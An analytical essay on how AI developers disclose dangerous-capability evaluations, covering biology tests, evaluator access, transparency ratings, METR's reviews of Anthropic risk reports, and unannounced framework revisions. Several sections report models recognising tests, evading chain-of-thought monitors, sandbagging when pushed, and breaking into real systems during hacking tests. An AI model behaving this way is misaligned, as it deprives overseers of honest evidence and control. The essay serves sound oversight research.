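The missing threshold is the biggest problem, because the step before it, the model beating the experts, is evidence against safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of models that could help a novice make a weapon would beat the experts on this test, as would 40% of models that couldn't. The likelihood ratio in favor of safety is then 40 ÷ 90, or 0.44, so someone who was 50% confident that the model was safe should become 31% confident after learning that it beat the experts.

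A company could still have good reasons to think the model safe. Written troubleshooting differs from skill at the bench, and a trial might have shown that novices with the model did no better than novices with a search engine. But the company has to state its reasons, because readers can't infer them from the score. A low score would have been easier to interpret. Reed and colleagues note that performance below human experts can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, if elicitation was thorough.

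### Strong results and reassuring conclusions

In June 2025 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made a broader version of this complaint in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He found that the same three companies often reported evaluation results in which their models seemed strong, yet concluded, usually without explaining why, that the models weren't too dangerous.

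OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model matched or clearly beat the experts on three, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation". OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, but did not explain how it knew that the models had not already passed that point.

Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests and concluded that the model did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon. Google DeepMind gave no human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini scored higher than experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the virology comparison mixed two test formats.

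Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous abilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones the decision depended on. It also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but as Stein-Perlman notes, a model can be weaker than a dangerous model and still be dangerous. In reporting on an earlier model, Anthropic had said that one biology benchmark was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out risk. It didn't mention this in the Claude 4 report, and said that the new models were below the threshold.

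Stein-Perlman's other complaint is that companies underestimate their models because they test them badly. Meta got 5% on one set of hacking tests, and other researchers got 100% with better elicitation. Google DeepMind raised a score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, and neither of these is about biology.

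Allowing a model more attempts at each task can greatly raise its score. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. Counting at least one success in ten is often the fairer measure for programming, because a user can run ten programs and keep the one that works. It's less clearly fair for biology, where a novice may be unable to tell which of ten protocols is right and might need weeks to try each one.

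None of this shows that the models were dangerous. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta's model wasn't dangerous, even though Meta's reasoning was wrong. He objects that readers had to take the conclusion on trust, which is a fair criticism of documents meant to provide evidence.

He also thinks companies should find it easy to say what would change their minds. Reed and colleagues are more sympathetic to the companies, because developers weigh several kinds of evidence together and a fixed cut-off on one test could be misleading. They suggest that a company publish beforehand an example of a set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, without binding itself to it. OpenAI already had internal "indicative thresholds", and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, so both had some of the material for such an example. A published threshold would also make it easier to notice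 if a company later moved it by revising its safety framework.

### The case for withholding detail

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. A sample question might contain hazardous information. A full account of the elicitation methods could help an attacker get dangerous answers out of the model, and it might also be commercially valuable. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have memorized them.

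Reed and colleagues propose ways around each problem. A developer can remove the pathogen's name from a sample question, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study, and one question gives away much less than the whole test. It can also show its full elicitation methods to an outside organisation, which publicly confirms that the methods followed good practice. Under STREAM, a company that withholds details can still meet a criterion if it gives a security reason and outsiders vouch for the details. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is an example of an outside organisation assessing a company's safety case.

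However, security concerns don't explain all the omissions. It's hard to see how knowing the number of questions on a test, how experts scored on it, or what score would have worried the company would help anyone make a weapon. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer could often get the first two from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

### System cards in 2026

A month after Stein-Perlman's post, OpenAI changed the kind of argument it made. The *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, reports that OpenAI treated the product as "High" in biological and chemical capability and activated the safeguards for that level. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model in August.

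A company that assumes its model may be dangerous has to show that its safeguards work, and no longer has to explain why a model that beats experts is harmless. This is a more honest way to deal with strong test results, and it removes much of Stein-Perlman's objection at this risk level. But the objection applies again at the next level, "Critical". OpenAI rated both models in its November 2026 release, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity, so readers need to know why the biology results didn't count as Critical too. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was "not so confident that they don't".

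OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the tests used to assess High biological capability, the tests used to assess Critical capability, and additional tests that are only informational. Headings like these would have resolved Stein-Perlman's complaint that he couldn't tell which of Anthropic's tests mattered to its decision.

The card also includes details that STREAM asks for. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes its description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. This is a good way to stop a model from answering from memory, and reporting the number of results lets readers see how small the test is. If a model predicted 15 of the 21 correctly (71%), the 95% confidence interval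 would run from about 50% to 86%. OpenAI describes the test as exploratory, which seems right.

Other parts of OpenAI's documentation have improved less evenly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for its jailbreak results. In the card's dated change log, OpenAI admits that it misconfigured a health test and corrected the scores, which is clearer than its handling of the o1 correction. But the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026) that the card has "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test and doesn't even give the number of questions.

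### Evaluators' access and conflicts of interest

An outside evaluation is stronger evidence if readers know who did it, what the developer let them test, and who paid them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) checked 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 for this kind of information. The reports came from developers and from outside organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI safety institute. For each topic, the researchers gave a report 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

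| Topic | Average score out of 2 |
| --- | --- |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| Their access and resources | 0.35 |
| How someone selected and paid them | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports had nothing about access or resources, and 17 had nothing about selection or pay. No report scored 2 on either topic. The o1 system card scored 1 for access and 0 for selection and pay. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described the evaluators' background, such as their record of evaluations.

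These scores measure disclosure, not independence. An evaluator with no conflict of interest gets a 0 if its report omits this, while one that depends on the developer for all its income could get a 2 by disclosing it. Without disclosure, readers can't tell whether an evaluator has a conflict of interest, or whether the company chose it because it is rigorous or because it is friendly.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much an evaluator's access can matter. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the same checkpoint with different safeguards. One test measured whether the model would help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. All the variants with the full production safeguards refused every request. An early variant without the separate biology filters refused only 2.1% of them, whereas earlier pre-release models without the filters had refused 100%. If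 SecureBio had been able to test only the version meant for the public, it would have reported perfect refusals without discovering that they depended almost entirely on the filters.

The model's failure to refuse some requests was a weakness because someone might get past the filters with a jailbreak, and OpenAI can turn the filters off for trusted users. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the same test. The fix is reassuring, but the 100% refusal rate is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI already knew which test the model had failed. A new set of requests would better show whether the fix works beyond that test.

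SecureBio's post is also an example of good disclosure. It names the variants, gives expert scores for comparison, and states that OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's abilities but SecureBio controlled the methods. The full report includes a review against AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations. SecureBio had little time, however. It got access on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

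### Why two transparency ratings disagree

Biology tests are a small part of what companies disclose, and ratings of their overall disclosure conflict. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The *AI Transparency Atlas* puts xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta at around 80%, but the Index gave xAI 14 out of 100, tied for last place.

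| | Transparency Index | Transparency Atlas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on model risks, safety tests and mitigations | 10 of 100 points | 49 of 100 points |
| Weight on training data, computing and similar inputs | 34 of 100 points | 20 of 100 points |
| Evidence | Reports by seven companies; researchers' searches for six | Public text found by automated search |
| Scoring | Two researchers for each indicator | Majority vote of three language models |
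| xAI | 14 | About 80% |
| Anthropic | Between 26 and 46 | About 80% |
| Meta | Between 26 and 46 | About 80% |

Much of the gap between the Index and Atlas scores comes from how they weight different topics. Leading developers publish a lot about safety tests and very little about how they built the model. In the Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing and other inputs. In the Atlas, a developer could publish nothing about its training data, hardware or energy use and still get 80%.

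The standards also differ. A company gets the Index's point for reproducible risk tests only if it publishes the code and prompts. The Atlas uses language models to score public text for "substantive, specific, and actionable information", which a company can provide without letting anyone repeat the test. The Atlas paper describes no check of these scores against human graders. It also refers to 23 subsections, but its table lists 36.

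Timing probably explains some of the difference for xAI. The Index assessed Grok 3, the company's flagship model in May 2025, while the Atlas reviewed documents that included a November card for Grok 4.1, which covers refusals and dual-use risks. The Index and the Atlas also looked at different Anthropic models, Claude 4 and Claude 4.5 respectively.

The drop from 58 to 40 is only a rough measure of declining transparency. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new and only 9 were unchanged, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made some of them stricter. They also added companies such as xAI and Alibaba. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted their own reports, but only seven did in 2025, and companies that prepare a report tend to score considerably higher. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

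Neither rating is much help in judging the risk from biological weapons. The Index has no indicator for them. In the Atlas, the item for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is worth 5 points, so a company could omit the subject and still get 95%. A company could also get all 5 points for a detailed account of tests on which its model beat the experts, even if it didn't explain why the model was safe. The Index did find that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't rule out that a high score on a biology test came partly from memorization.

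### When the model recognises the test

Even full disclosure of a test isn't enough if the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed to recognise tests more often than GPT-6 Astra did. According to the model card's summary, which Mowshowitz goes through point by point, the new model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Both findings make the card's good results less convincing.

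Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass a behavioural test. A safe model is then 4.5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. If we initially thought a model was 50% likely to be safe, a pass would raise that to 82%. Now suppose that half of the unsafe models recognise the test and always behave well when they do. Then 60% of unsafe models pass, the ratio falls to 1.5, and a pass raises the 50% only to 60%.

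Published rates of test awareness are hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. An earlier Forkast article gives 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Sol's figure counts only cases in which the model mentioned the test, and a model can notice a test without mentioning it, so Sol wasn't necessarily worse at spotting tests. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* makes the same argument about GPT-6 Astra. In one contrived scenario, the model's written reasoning discussed how it would be graded in at least half of the runs, but the true rate of awareness may have been higher.

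In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, and "oversight gaming" when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Only oversight gaming makes a score wrong, since recognising a test is harmless if the model then does what it would have done anyway. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

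A model might deliberately do badly on a biology test, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High capability and slightly better overall on those for Critical capability. Mowshowitz was concerned about sandbagging, though he said this was more because he worries about it in general than because of these scores. The GPT-6 Astra card gives some grounds for concern, because when OpenAI pushed that model to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it. This shows that the model can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted.

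SecureBio's results look more like ordinary variation than deliberate underperformance. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model gained about three points on the virology test, reaching 61%, and improved slightly on another test of pathogen knowledge. It did worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. A model trying to seem harmless would have little reason to score nearly three times as high as the experts did on the virology test. But the results can't rule out deliberate underperformance, because the model might recognise SecureBio's tests too.

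Sandbagging would have little effect on the High rating, since OpenAI already assumes the model is dangerous at that level and applies the safeguards. It would matter for the decision that the model is not Critical, which depends on the test results reflecting the model's full ability.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks* describes a method that recreates real use as closely as possible. GPT-5.2 had recognised the older tests as tests 99.72% of the time, and the new method lowered that rate sharply. OpenAI also compared the method's predictions with what happened after release, and found that the predicted frequency was off by a factor of ten or more for only one kind of misbehaviour. The method will probably work less well for biological weapons. Very few real users seriously try to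 build one, so a test that simulates such an attempt is likely to look unusual to the model however realistic the setting is.

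## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

If a model can recognise tests, its developer needs other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves when the company's own staff use it. Most such records are confidential. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) draws on them to argue that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR read an internal version that included examples left out of the public one. It agreed that the risk was probably low but didn't think Anthropic had shown this.

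### Anthropic's case for low risk

A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Anthropic was concerned with models that use powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Such a model might, for instance, alter the results of safety research. The report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2.

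Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). This is a credible but small admission. The argument for "low" considers three types of misalignment.

| Type of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the danger | Anthropic's view of its safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |
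| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |

Anthropic had the least confidence in its safeguards against hidden misalignment that affects most of what a model does, so it mainly argued that no such misalignment existed. Earlier models with similar training hadn't shown any, and Anthropic's pre-release assessments hadn't found any. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to spot. Anthropic also thought it unlikely that a model would behave well throughout training and badly afterwards.

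Much of Anthropic's argument relies on not having seen signs of misalignment, which works only if a misaligned model would have shown them. Anthropic therefore begins by claiming that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If that claim is wrong, most of Anthropic's other claims become much weaker.

Anthropic was fairly open about the weak points. It listed as limitations that its models might be better at covert action, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed. When it published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of an incident during the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests of Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further sections about agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and about a production training run in which Anthropic trained directly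 on misaligned behaviour. Such damaging admissions make the rest of the report more believable, but only if Anthropic didn't leave out something worse.

### METR's verdict

METR's reviewers could check part of what Anthropic had left out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

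The doubt about the methods is the most serious criticism. If Anthropic would have called the risk low whether or not it was, its conclusion is almost no evidence that the risk was low. Readers would then need another reason to believe the conclusion, and METR's reason was that the models had limited capabilities.

A risk that is low because the model isn't very capable may not stay low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company's model has a 10% chance of being misaligned and a 1% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that the company's safeguards fail 50% of the time. If a catastrophe requires all three, multiplying them gives a risk of 0.05%. A second company has the same 10% chance of misalignment and a far more capable model (50%), but its safeguards fail only 1% of the time, so its risk is also 0.05%. If the first company's next model is as capable as the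 second company's, and nothing else changes, its risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5%. Both companies could truthfully have reported the same low risk before that, but only the second company's risk would stay low with a more capable model, because its safeguards rarely fail.

Anthropic's models have improved since July. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR's agreement about the July models therefore doesn't automatically extend to newer ones.

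METR had already judged a conclusion separately from the argument for it in May, when it reviewed a different section of Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and METR's own earlier research had found that people seldom give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate the work completely.

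METR said it "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests since the model's release suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. So Anthropic was probably right, but the February report alone gave readers no good reason to think so.

A bad argument for a true conclusion does no immediate harm, but Anthropic could use it again for its next model, when the conclusion may be false. If Opus 4.6 had been able to automate research, a small survey with coarse questions might well have missed it.

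Anthropic's known responses to the two reviews were modest. In May METR expected the company to revise the public version of its February report. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to wording and method after feedback from Anthropic, but kept all their conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, and did neither. The review's criticism is more credible than its agreement, because a company with a veto can block unfavourable reviews and let favourable ones through.

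### What the withheld examples changed

Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters because much of the report's argument depends on Anthropic having looked for misbehaviour and found none that was catastrophic.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden misalignment, and then learns that monitoring found no sign of it. The chance falls to about 2% if the monitoring would catch such a problem 90% of the time, but only to about 15% if it would catch it 30% of the time. (These numbers are invented and assume that the monitoring never raises a false alarm.) A reader of the public report might therefore make the first estimate while a reader of the internal one makes the second, even if neither has seen the model do anything catastrophic.

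The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

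A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so the public statement may well have been accurate. But Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at double the earlier rate of progress, and readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the company was to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

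In both cases, the private material made the public version look too reassuring. Two cases from one company are not enough to show a general pattern, and a company may have good security reasons for withholding an example of a monitoring failure. Still, readers shouldn't assume that seeing withheld evidence would, on average, leave their view of the risk unchanged.

Preparing material for an outsider can also turn up things the company didn't know. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them a real connection. Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that while assembling transcripts for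 METR in August, the company came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The July disclosure was honest as far as anyone knows, but it was incomplete. Anthropic, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, and it did so because it had to gather its records for someone else. A company that writes a report only for the public may never do that.

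### Who controls an outside review

The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic have varied a great deal. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw unredacted drafts and an internal review, and interviewed staff. For its review of a similar report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that were left out of the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The October 2026 review of the misalignment section relied on one document, which gave METR less information than it had for either of the other two. METR published three pieces under different terms that autumn.

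| Publication | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | The internal report | Could veto or redact anything | No redactions |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |
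| Summary of tests on Mythos 5.2, November | The model, through its programming interface, and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit | METR approved the final text |

METR could freely share the main conclusions about risk from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

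The October review was published intact even though Anthropic could have blocked it, but the public version of the November assessment lacked most of its best evidence. This may be partly because METR had seen much more by November, and so had more confidential information it could reveal. Deeper access probably improves an evaluator's judgement, but it can leave the public with less of the evidence behind that judgement.

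A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued against relying on such judgements. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that companies' claims about losing control of AI were "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She wanted outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and independent scientists could form their own views. Published evidence would also show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies they assess. Cotra accepted that some redactions were unavoidable and that METR's own reports fell short of full transparency.

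Her point about friendly evaluators applies to METR too. Readers of the redacted assessment must trust that METR weighed the hidden evidence well, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's record of publicly disagreeing with Anthropic is a reason to trust it, but doesn't show that it interpreted this evidence correctly.

Anthropic has since begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It argued that publishing some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see it on the public's behalf and publish reasoned conclusions. The team's six members can publish their findings without an Anthropic veto, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive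 findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Anthropic also set criteria for evaluators, such as holding no equity in the company they evaluate. These are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and picked the evaluators. OpenAI described a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a lot if it lasted until after a model's release.

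Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) defines four levels of assurance that can be used to compare such arrangements, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. METR's October review would rank low on this scale because nobody can tell from a company's own report what it left out. Evaluators working inside the company should rank higher because they can look for omissions, but they still depend on access that the company grants voluntarily.

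An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Outside review will then no longer depend on a developer's invitation, but how much the public learns will depend on what auditors must examine and how much of their findings is published. For example, an auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its own safety framework could approve the August report without assessing whether the company's monitoring justified a "low" rating.

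## Unannounced changes to frontier safety frameworks

An auditor who checks a company against its safety framework uses the current version, which the company may have loosened since the last audit. System cards have the same weakness, because the framework defines the danger thresholds they refer to. A card's statement that a model stayed below a threshold is less reassuring if the company has raised that threshold. Most readers learn what changed from the company's account of the revision. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much those accounts leave out.

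### How Zhu traced 710 commitments

Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and anything the developers had published to explain their revisions. Seven developers had released more than one labelled version, and Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Within each pair, Zhu compared the statements that commit the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may".

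For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the matching passage in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu then recorded commitments that appeared only in the newer version as additions. This produced 710 entries, which represent fewer than 710 distinct commitments because a commitment that lasted through several revisions has an entry for each revision.

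A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, the threshold or trigger, who acts, how strongly the commitment binds the developer, how much the developer discloses, or what a result leads to. For example, replacing "we will" with "we aim to" is material, as is dropping an item from a list that begins with "including". Rewording a commitment at the same strength is not material, nor is dropping an item from a list of examples. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

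The last step was to ask whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction.

| Code | Change | Developer's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | Meta no longer rules out releasing a "high" risk model, and may deploy it with mitigations | Meta stated this in its list of changes |
| Partly announced | Microsoft will discuss improving its framework at least every 12 months, instead of every 6 | Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" |
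| Silent | OpenAI's promise to enable external research and government access became a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | OpenAI listed 12 changes and left this one out |

A developer doesn't have to name each commitment for Zhu to count a change as announced. It is enough to identify a group of commitments and state which way they moved. The study then calculates two rates, which differ only in how they treat partly announced changes:

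strict silent rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient silent rate = silent ÷ all material changes

### What developers left out

Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account of what had changed. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 64% (252 of 392, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 69%). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out, is 30% (118 of 392).

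| Revision | Type of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
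| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu excluded the 88 material changes in those revisions from both rates. Counting these changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

A long account of a revision can still leave out changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, its largest revision. GovAI explains that the earlier policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic was open about loosening such unilateral commitments, but it didn't mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, but with only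 eight revisions, both this pattern and the difference between lists (61%) and prose (70%) could be chance.

Developers also weakened commitments more often than they strengthened them. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all 12 revisions, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Developers also made 173 additions, and with these included, the share falls to about 48% of all material changes. Neither percentage measures whether a framework became weaker overall, because adding a promise to hold an annual meeting counts as much as removing a promise not to release a dangerous model.

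Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. This is the study's most troubling result, because it suggests that companies' accounts make their revisions look better than they are, but the evidence for it is thin. Under the lenient standard, the two rates are almost the same, at 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the general subject of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but were less clear about how it had changed.

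Google DeepMind also accounts for most of the gap between weakenings and strengthenings under the strict standard. In its two revisions, all 23 weakenings were silent, compared with 6 of 17 strengthenings. Without those revisions, 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings were silent, and the gap falls from 18 points to 6. Weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight revisions, but several revisions had only two to four strengthenings. Zhu's significance test (p = 0.022) overstates the certainty because it treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share one account.

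### Anthropic's revision from 3.0 to 3.1

Anthropic has published redlines, marked-up copies that show every insertion and deletion, for five of its framework revisions. Zhu assigned those revisions a silent rate of zero, since readers can see every change, and left them out of the 64%. To check that rate, Zhu traced one of them in full, the April 2026 revision from version 3.0 to 3.1.

On its version-history page, Anthropic described two "minor updates", neither of which significantly changed the substance, and some smaller edits for style and clarity. One update concerned the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The wording in version 3.0 could have meant doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives the example of a baseline in which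 better algorithms and more computing together produce a 9-fold gain each year. Two years of such progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Zhu found 61 commitments and five material changes, four of which were weakenings and one an addition. The redline marks all five. Zhu then set the redline aside and used only the version-history entry and the changelog inside the policy:

| Change | Code without the redline |
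| --- | --- |
| Three of the five | Announced |
| How Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports | Partly announced, because Anthropic named the subject but not the direction |
| The comparison that decides when an internal model needs to be in a risk report | Silent |

Without the redline, the strict rate is (1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 40% and the lenient rate is 1 ÷ 5 = 20%. With the redline, both are zero. Five changes are too few to estimate a rate (the 95% interval for the 40% rate is about 12% to 77%), but they show how a redline can fill gaps in a written account. The silent change also matters to anyone who relies on Anthropic's risk reports, because it affects which models the reports have to cover.

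Anthropic may have been right to call its updates minor, because under Zhu's definition a small change to one commitment is material even if the policy as a whole works much as before.

The redline has 15 marked passages, six of which are editorial, and readers have to work out for themselves which of the others matter. In its publications, Anthropic doesn't state the direction of the two changes that it didn't fully announce. A redline would be even harder to use for a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, where most of the text would be marked.

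### Language-model coders and a single author

A Claude model did the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries one by one and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. The same model then coded everything three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any of these runs differed from the existing codes. New instances of the model coded those entries again without seeing the earlier codes, and Zhu settled the remaining disagreements.

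Zhu was the only human coder, wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis about the result. The checks therefore show that different Claude models apply the rules similarly, but they don't show that the rules or Zhu's judgements are right. In a final check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was only 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, below the usual minimum of 0.67.

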